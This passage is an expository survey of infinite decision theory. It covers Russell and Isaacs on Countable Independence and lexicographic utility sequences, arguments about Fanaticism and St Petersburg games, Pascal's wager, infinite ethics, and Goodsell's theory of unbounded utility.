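The construction starts with the most important scale and works down, so a hierarchy of infinite goods can be endless only in the downward direction. Suppose an outcome specifies how happy someone is on each day from today on, on a scale from 0 to 1. This person could use the daily levels as their utility sequence, with today first. They would then prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly happier today to perfect happiness on every later day. This ranking satisfies Countable Independence, however unwise it seems.

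The reverse priority, in which each day matters infinitely more than the day before, violates the axiom. Let *x*ₙ be the outcome in which the person is happy on day *n* only, and let a life with no happy days be the baseline. Consider this lottery:

*L* = ½*x*₁ + ¼*x*₂ + ⅛*x*₃ + …

*L* includes a 1/2048 chance of *x*₁₁. For this person, that chance alone is better than *x*₁₀ for sure, and all the other results of *L* are better than the baseline, so *L* is better than *x*₁₀. The same reasoning works for every other day, which makes *L* improper. If there were only a thousand days, the person could consistently put later days first, because the last day would be at the top of the hierarchy.

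Limitedness also excludes an endless series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as bad as the one before, relative to a baseline.

Some permitted hierarchies have too many levels to number with finite numbers alone. Russell and Isaacs imagine someone who puts each Monday ahead of all later Mondays, each Tuesday ahead of all later Tuesdays, and every Monday ahead of every Tuesday. The Mondays take entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the first Tuesday is entry ω. Infinitely many levels of importance separate next Monday from next Tuesday. Larger sets of outcomes can require longer sequences, and no single ordinal is long enough for all of them.

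Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising and have no hope of defending it by intuition. They accept it only because it follows from Countable Independence. A critic could reply that someone who gives priority to later days seems no more confused than someone who gives priority to earlier ones. The asymmetry therefore also counts against the axiom, in addition to its conflict with Methuselah's preferences.

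### Four equivalent conditions

Russell and Isaacs combine these results in what they call the Equivalence Theorem. For any transitive and complete ranking of lotteries, the following are equivalent:

1. Countable Independence.
2. The Extended Outcome Principle, which requires that some possible outcome could be worth exactly as much as each lottery.
3. Limitedness together with ordinary Independence.
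4. Representation by lexicographically ordered sequences of bounded real utilities, with some ordinal as their length.

The first condition implies the second because we can treat the lotteries themselves as the extra outcomes and use Countable Independence to rank lotteries over them. The second implies the third because a doubling sequence would let us build a St Petersburg lottery that no outcome could match. The third implies the fourth by Russell's construction of the sequences, which needs only Independence and the absence of doubling sequences. The fourth implies the first by the recipe.

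Given Independence, Limitedness amounts to two requirements. First, there can be no endless sequence of things, each infinitely better than the one before. Second, for any lottery and baseline, there must be a limit to how many times better another lottery can be without being infinitely better. For example, if home is the baseline, a certain trip to the park is a hundred times better for Maggie than a 1% chance of one, and no lottery that excludes the aquarium can beat that.

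Limitedness has to cover lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose each outcome has a utility pair (*x*, 1/*x*), where *x* is greater than 0 and at most 1, and we rank lotteries by their average pairs, using the second entry only to break ties in the first. The outcomes contain no doubling sequence, because *x* decides every comparison between them and cannot exceed 1. No lottery is better than all its outcomes either, because the average of *x* lies between the values *x* could take.

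But we can hold the average of *x* at 1/2 while the average second entry grows. The baseline is the outcome (1/2, 2) for certain. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of (1/4, 4) and a 1/3 chance of (1, 1) averages (1/2, 3). A lottery with a 4/7 chance of (1/8, 8) and a 3/7 chance of (1, 1) averages (1/2, 5). Continuing in this way gives average second entries of 9, 17, 33 and so on. The improvements over the baseline are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, each more than twice the one before.

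If we give these lotteries probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the second entry of the mixture is 1 + 3/4 + 5/8 + 9/16 + …. Every term is greater than 1/2, so the sum is infinite. The mixture is better than every lottery it contains, so Countable Independence fails even though nothing looks wrong with the outcomes themselves.

### Later theorems and infinite mixtures

Later work has extended expected utility in other ways, usually without a rule for infinite mixtures. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply Hausner's lexicographic theorem to sequences of decisions, with machine learning in mind. In one of their cases, the reverse of Maggie's, an outcome is so unsafe that any lottery that risks it is worse than every safe lottery. If Continuity holds among the safe outcomes, a pair of utilities is enough to represent the preferences, and the chance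 of avoiding the unsafe outcome takes priority.

Shakerinava and colleagues assume Independence only for mixtures of two lotteries, and state their theorems for utilities with finitely many entries. The example of the person who puts today ahead of tomorrow, tomorrow ahead of the day after, and so on forever shows that finitely many entries are not always enough when there are infinitely many outcomes.

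In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) make the opposite choice to Russell, giving up Completeness but keeping a form of Continuity. They ask when a set of real-valued utilities can represent a ranking, where one option is at least as good as another if every utility in the set gives it at least as high a value. Their rule also covers only mixtures of two options.

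Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, give up Continuity and allow unbounded payoffs. They rank gambles, which assign a number to each possible state of the world. Their utilities are expressions such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², where ε is infinitesimal and negative powers of ε are infinite. These expressions can represent any complete ranking of a suitable space of gambles if the ranking is coherent, which means roughly that no finite set of exchanges the person would accept is certain to leave them worse off. Nonstandard numbers, a version of the real line with infinite and infinitesimal members, can also represent such rankings under a similar finite condition. Neither approach imposes any condition on infinite mixtures.

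These theorems do not give Lin a fair price for the St Petersburg ticket. An infinite number may represent the ticket's rank among other gambles, but no outcome could be worth exactly as much as the ticket.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, defends unbounded utility using hyperreal numbers. Ord objects that bounded utilities force people to change their values even in finite cases, and prefers to give the St Petersburg game an infinite expected value. Such values violate the usual Continuity axiom. Ord considers it reasonable either to give up the axiom or to restate it to allow infinitesimal probabilities. But the game's value depends on how we arrange the sum. If *N* is the infinite number of terms, adding one term for each coin flip gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = *N*. Adding one term for each possible payout ($1, $2, $3 and so on) gives only about log₂ *N*, because most of those payouts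 have probability zero. Ord adopts the second arrangement. Russell's utilities are bounded, so every arrangement gives the same total.

The two theories also allow different hierarchies. Ord describes gambles with expected values of *N*ᵏ for every *k* between 0 and 1, where any positive chance of a gamble with a higher *k* beats a gamble with a lower *k*. The gambles with *k* equal to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on form an endless series in which each is infinitely better than the one before. Countable Independence forbids such a series.

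## Tiny chances of saving vast numbers: fanaticism and infinite ethics

Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a much larger number. If the gamble fails, nobody is saved. A rescuer who maximises the expected number of lives saved will gamble as soon as the larger number exceeds a million. The same goes for a chance of one in a trillion, or any other positive chance, if enough lives are at stake. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, states the general thesis, Fanaticism, roughly as follows:

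For any finite good *x* and any probability *p* greater than zero, there is some finite good *y* such that getting *y* with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *x* for sure.

Russell's leading example comes from Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that a future in which humanity settles the stars would contain an immense number of happy lives. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting the risk of losing that future by one part in a trillion trillion would be better than saving a hundred thousand people directly.

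Fanaticism does not require every life to count equally. Goodsell considers a utility that grows with the square root of the number of happy lives, so that a hundred times as many lives bring only ten times the utility. A rescuer with this utility still accepts odds of one in a million if more than a trillion lives are at stake, rather than more than a million.

Most people recoil from such gambles. Russell and Isaacs give that reaction little weight because people have poor intuitions about large numbers. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000.

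### From coin flips to long shots

Countable Independence excludes Fanaticism, and this can be proved without tiny probabilities. Let *x*₁ be saving one person. By Fanaticism with *p* = 1/2, there is some *x*₂ such that a coin flip for *x*₂ is better than *x*₁ for sure. Applying Fanaticism to *x*₂ gives an *x*₃, and so on without end. Each good is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to saving nobody, so these goods form a doubling sequence. *Infinite Prospects* does not spell out this derivation, but it follows directly from the definition of Limitedness.

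A half chance of *x*₃ is better than *x*₂, so by ordinary Independence, a quarter chance of *x*₃ is better than a half chance of *x*₂, which is better than *x*₁. After twenty steps, a less than one in a million chance of *x*₂₁ is better than saving one person for sure. Anyone who accepts Independence and wants to avoid this conclusion must refuse one of the coin flips. They must hold that some finite good is so great that no larger finite good is worth risking it on a coin flip.

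### Two independent games

Russell's Theorem 6 refutes Fanaticism without assuming Independence or completeness. It uses two principles:

- **Stochastic Dominance.** This is outcome dominance, applied to options that may depend on different coins. Options that give the same outcomes the same probabilities are equally good, and moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones is an improvement.
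- **Negative Reflection.** Take any question whose possible answers all have positive probability. If *Y* is not better than *X* given any of the answers, then *Y* is not better than *X*.

Imagine two St Petersburg games. Game *X* flips coin A until it lands heads and saves 2ⁿ people if this takes *n* flips. Game *Y* does the same with coin B but saves 2ⁿ + 1 people. *Y* is better by Stochastic Dominance.

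If coin B takes four flips, *Y* saves 17 people. For a rescuer who maximises expected lives saved, *X* is better than saving 17 people for sure, or any other finite number. So *Y* is not better than *X* given that coin B takes four flips, or any other number of flips. Negative Reflection then implies that *Y* is not better than *X* overall, which contradicts the first result.

Other fanatics may need prizes that grow faster. We can let *x*₁ be nothing and choose each later *x*ₙ so that a 1/2ⁿ chance of it is better than *x*ₙ₋₁ for sure. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist. If *X* gives *x*ₙ after *n* flips and *Y* gives *x*ₙ₊₁, the same contradiction follows.

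Another reason a defender of Fanaticism might reject Negative Reflection is that, together with Stochastic Dominance, it implies that all outcomes are comparable, which many philosophers deny. But Russell shows that Fanaticism is also refuted by Positive Reflection, which allows incomparable outcomes. Under this principle, an option that is at least as good as another given every answer is at least as good overall. If all options are comparable, the two Reflection principles are equivalent, and the extended sure-thing principle implies both.

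### Distant galaxies and ancient civilisations

Both arguments for Fanaticism that Russell examines appeal to events that nobody's choice can affect. The first, from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better.

Suppose one option gives a 90% chance of creating a vast number *N* of happy lives, and another gives a 1% chance of creating a much smaller number *n*. The first is clearly better. Now suppose that *n* happy people will also live in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the first gamble would succeed. If we count them, the first option gives a 90% chance of *N* + *n* lives and the second a 91% chance of *n*. By Separability the first is still better, so a slightly lower chance of far more lives is an improvement. Repeating this step enough times leads from a certainty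 of some happy lives to a minute chance of vastly more.

The trouble is that Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a compact version of the proof. In the Heads game, a coin that lands heads starts a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and tails creates none. The Tails game reverses the roles of heads and tails. The two games are equally good. Now add a distant copy of the Heads game, run on the same flips, to each:

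| | Probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads + Heads | 0 lives | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Tails + Heads | 2 lives | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The pattern continues in the same way, so Tails + Heads is better. Separability would make the two equally good.

The second argument, from an earlier paper by Wilkinson, starts from our great uncertainty about how much happiness and suffering the ancient Indus Valley contained. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding the valley's unknown value to both a risky option and a safe one can make the risky total stochastically dominate the safe total. Someone who rejects Fanaticism must then call the risky option better now, while knowing that it would not be better whatever they might discover about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson finds this absurd. But the absurdity comes from violating Negative Reflection, which refutes Fanaticism when combined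 with Stochastic Dominance, so the argument's premises are inconsistent.

Russell finds neither argument persuasive, but he does not conclude that Fanaticism is false: "I don't know." Weaker versions of the same principles still support Fanaticism. For example, Separability restricted to options with finitely many outcomes is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument.

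Another argument combines the finite sure-thing principle with the rule that a *known* background makes no difference. Suppose, for example, that *n* happy lives have utility −1/2ⁿ, which never rises above zero. Adding ten happy lives in the distant past divides every utility by 1,024, so no ranking changes. But if unhappy lives count as negative numbers, ten of them have utility −1,024, and utility has no lower limit. A tiny chance of enough misery is then worse than a large certain loss. With some further assumptions, Russell proves that anyone who accepts both principles must accept either Fanaticism or its counterpart for losses. It is difficult to find a reason for the weaker principles that does not support the stronger ones equally well.

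Wilkinson tries to meet this challenge by conceding that full Separability fails and restricting it to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the counterexample, because the Heads and Tails games are not independent of the distant Heads game. It still supports the argument for Fanaticism, since what happened in the Indus Valley is independent of present choices.

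The extended sure-thing principle would justify this restricted Separability, but a fanatic cannot accept that principle. Wilkinson therefore proposes a weaker one, which applies only if every answer to a question leaves the same pair of options, with the same amount of value added to both. Learning about the Indus Valley meets this condition, but learning the payoff of one St Petersburg game does not, because it fixes the value of that game and leaves the other uncertain.

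This gives the fanatic a principled place to stop, although Wilkinson doesn't prove that the resulting principles are consistent. A fanatic who violates the extended principle still faces regret and aversion to free information. The position also commits the fanatic to more than Fanaticism, because restricted Separability and Stochastic Dominance together imply nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory, which leaves almost no room for caution about risk.

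### Pascal's wager survives

Countable Independence excludes Fanaticism about finite goods but permits a similar attitude to infinite ones. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes Pascal's wager with three outcomes: eternal bliss for a believer if God exists, a life spent in error for a believer if God does not exist, and the life of a non-believer. In Russell's framework we can give these the utilities (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). If God exists with probability *p*, believing is worth (*p*, 0) and not believing is worth (0, 1), so believing is better for any positive *p*.

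The sequences also rank a 50% chance of bliss, worth (0.5, 0), above a 1% chance, worth (0.01, 0). If bliss were instead worth +∞, both chances would have the same expected value.

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2021) compare two coin flips that both yield infinite utility on heads. On tails, one yields 10,000 and the other −10,000. The single-infinity model gives both flips infinite expected utility, but Independence requires the flip with 10,000 to be better, since the two differ only on tails. If utilities are instead represented as sequences and compared entry by entry, the flips tie on the first entry, and the flip with 10,000 is better on a later one.

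The fanatic and the Pascalian both act on minute probabilities. The fanatic needs a larger prize as the chance shrinks, while for the Pascalian a single prize is enough however small the chance. Goodsell draws this distinction for utilities in general. Only the fanatic's preferences create a doubling sequence, so adopting Countable Independence to avoid basing one's choices on tiny chances gives only partial protection.

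### Worlds with infinitely many people

Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare worlds that may contain infinitely many people. The theorem in Russell's 2020 paper applies to any set of outcomes, including such worlds, so we can infer what it implies for them, although the paper does not discuss infinite populations.

Value is therefore bounded within each level, where a level is a range of value in which nothing is infinitely better than anything else. Even if every world with infinitely many happy people is infinitely better than every world with finitely many, the value of finite populations cannot grow without limit, because it must still stop doubling at some point. The same is true among the infinite worlds.

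Countable Independence also implies that the levels cannot ascend for ever. Set theory describes an endless series of infinite sizes, each larger than the last. A ranking would violate Countable Independence if it made a happy population of each size infinitely better than one of the size before. A ranking could still compare worlds by some infinite feature first and use finite differences only to break ties.

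The theorem does not determine which infinite worlds are better, and its assumption of completeness is especially demanding here. Russell cites Amanda Askell's 2018 result that no complete ranking of worlds with infinite populations can both place a world higher whenever everyone is better off in it and stay the same when people swap levels of welfare.

Goodsell connects ethics with the infinite sure-thing principle more directly, through a principle called Anteriority, according to which two lotteries are equally good if they give each possible person the same chances of each level of welfare. Goodsell proved that Anteriority conflicts with very modest principles of decision theory if there are infinitely many *possible* people, even if every outcome contains only finitely many.

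The Heads and Tails games can illustrate the conflict between Anteriority and Stochastic Dominance. Suppose the nearby game and the distant game create different people. Switching the nearby game from Heads to Tails leaves each possible person's chance of existing unchanged, so Anteriority implies that Heads + Heads and Tails + Heads are equally good. Stochastic Dominance implies that Tails + Heads is better. Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false, and rejects appeals to unaffected people in ancient Egypt because they would support Anteriority.

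### The case for unbounded value

The strongest reasons to doubt Countable Independence come from ordinary judgements about finite goods. Vann McGee argued in 1999 that bounded utility has an absurd consequence. Each extra stretch of happiness must eventually add almost nothing, so a thousand years of utter happiness starting at some future date would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs note that this argument assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of one's life is like. Methuselah would rather have any positive chance of enough extra years than a dollar, and his preference does not depend on that assumption.

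Goodsell gives a version about other people's lives. Suppose happy lives have bounded utility, and *n* is a number so large that further lives add almost nothing. A fair coin decides between two situations. On heads, there is only one person, who is happy. On tails, 100*n* babies are born. We can choose between two policies:

- **Chocolate.** On heads, the solitary person gets a chocolate bar. On tails, *n* of the babies survive to live happily and the others die painlessly.
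- **No Chocolate.** On heads, there is no chocolate bar. On tails, all 100*n* survive and live happily.

If *n* is large enough, Chocolate has the higher expected utility, because the bar adds more utility than the other 99*n* lives. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous.

A person could escape this example by using Russell's sequences, with lives in the first entry and chocolate in the second, so that no amount of chocolate outweighs a life. This doesn't help if we replace the chocolate bar with a second happy person, provided that no number of lives is infinitely better than one. For large enough *n*, that one extra life on heads would outweigh 99*n* lives on tails.

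Another of Goodsell's examples involves only lives. Suppose a half chance of saving ten people is better than saving one for sure. With *n* groups of ten, the choice is between saving one person from each group for sure and a half chance of saving everybody. If the value of saving *n* lives is already close to the upper limit, the sure option is better, even though the gamble would be better for each group considered alone.

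Russell and Isaacs are especially moved by cases about impartially saving large numbers of people, because a conflict between rationality and morality troubles them more than one between rationality and self-interest. In the end, they remain undecided.

### Keeping unbounded utility

Goodsell's theory of unbounded utility, also set out in *Decision theory unbound*, gives up the extended sure-thing principle but keeps transitivity, completeness, Savage's finite principle and Stochastic Dominance. For simplicity, it leaves out infinitely good outcomes.

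Goodsell proves that the theory is consistent. The proof relies on a way to compare lotteries whose expected utility may be undefined. For a given cap *t*, every utility above *t* is treated as *t* and every utility below −*t* as −*t*, so each lottery has a finite expectation. One lottery counts as at least as good as another if its capped expectation is at least as high for every sufficiently large cap. For example, adding one unit to every prize in the St Petersburg game raises the capped expectation at every large cap. Some pairs remain unranked because the lottery with the higher capped expectation may keep changing as the cap grows, but a standard set-theoretic technique extends the method to a complete ranking. Russell cites Luc Lauwers's proof that the existence of such a ranking depends on the axiom of choice, so nobody can write one down.

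Without the extended sure-thing principle, one option can be better than another even though it is worse given every possible answer to some question. The theory also doesn't imply all of expected utility theory. For example, a lottery that yields utility *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of exactly 2, but its capped expectation is always below 2, so the capped ranking places it below a sure utility of 2. Goodsell accepts this gap because the natural argument for closing it would rely on the rejected principle.

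Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) adds principles that settle some questions the theory leaves open. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, should preserve the ranking of lotteries, while changing the sign of every utility should reverse it. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with the rest of the theory.

They give exact values to some lotteries that have no expected utility. Let *A* yield −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The sum for its expected utility is −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. But *A* is equivalent to a half chance of −2 and a half chance of −2*A*, the lottery obtained by multiplying every utility in *A* by −2. If *A* were better than −1/2, then −2*A* would be worse than 1, and the mixture would be worse than ½(−2) + ½(1) = −1/2. Since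 the mixture is *A*, this is impossible. The same reasoning shows that *A* cannot be worse than −1/2, so it is worth exactly −1/2. The original St Petersburg game still has no such value.
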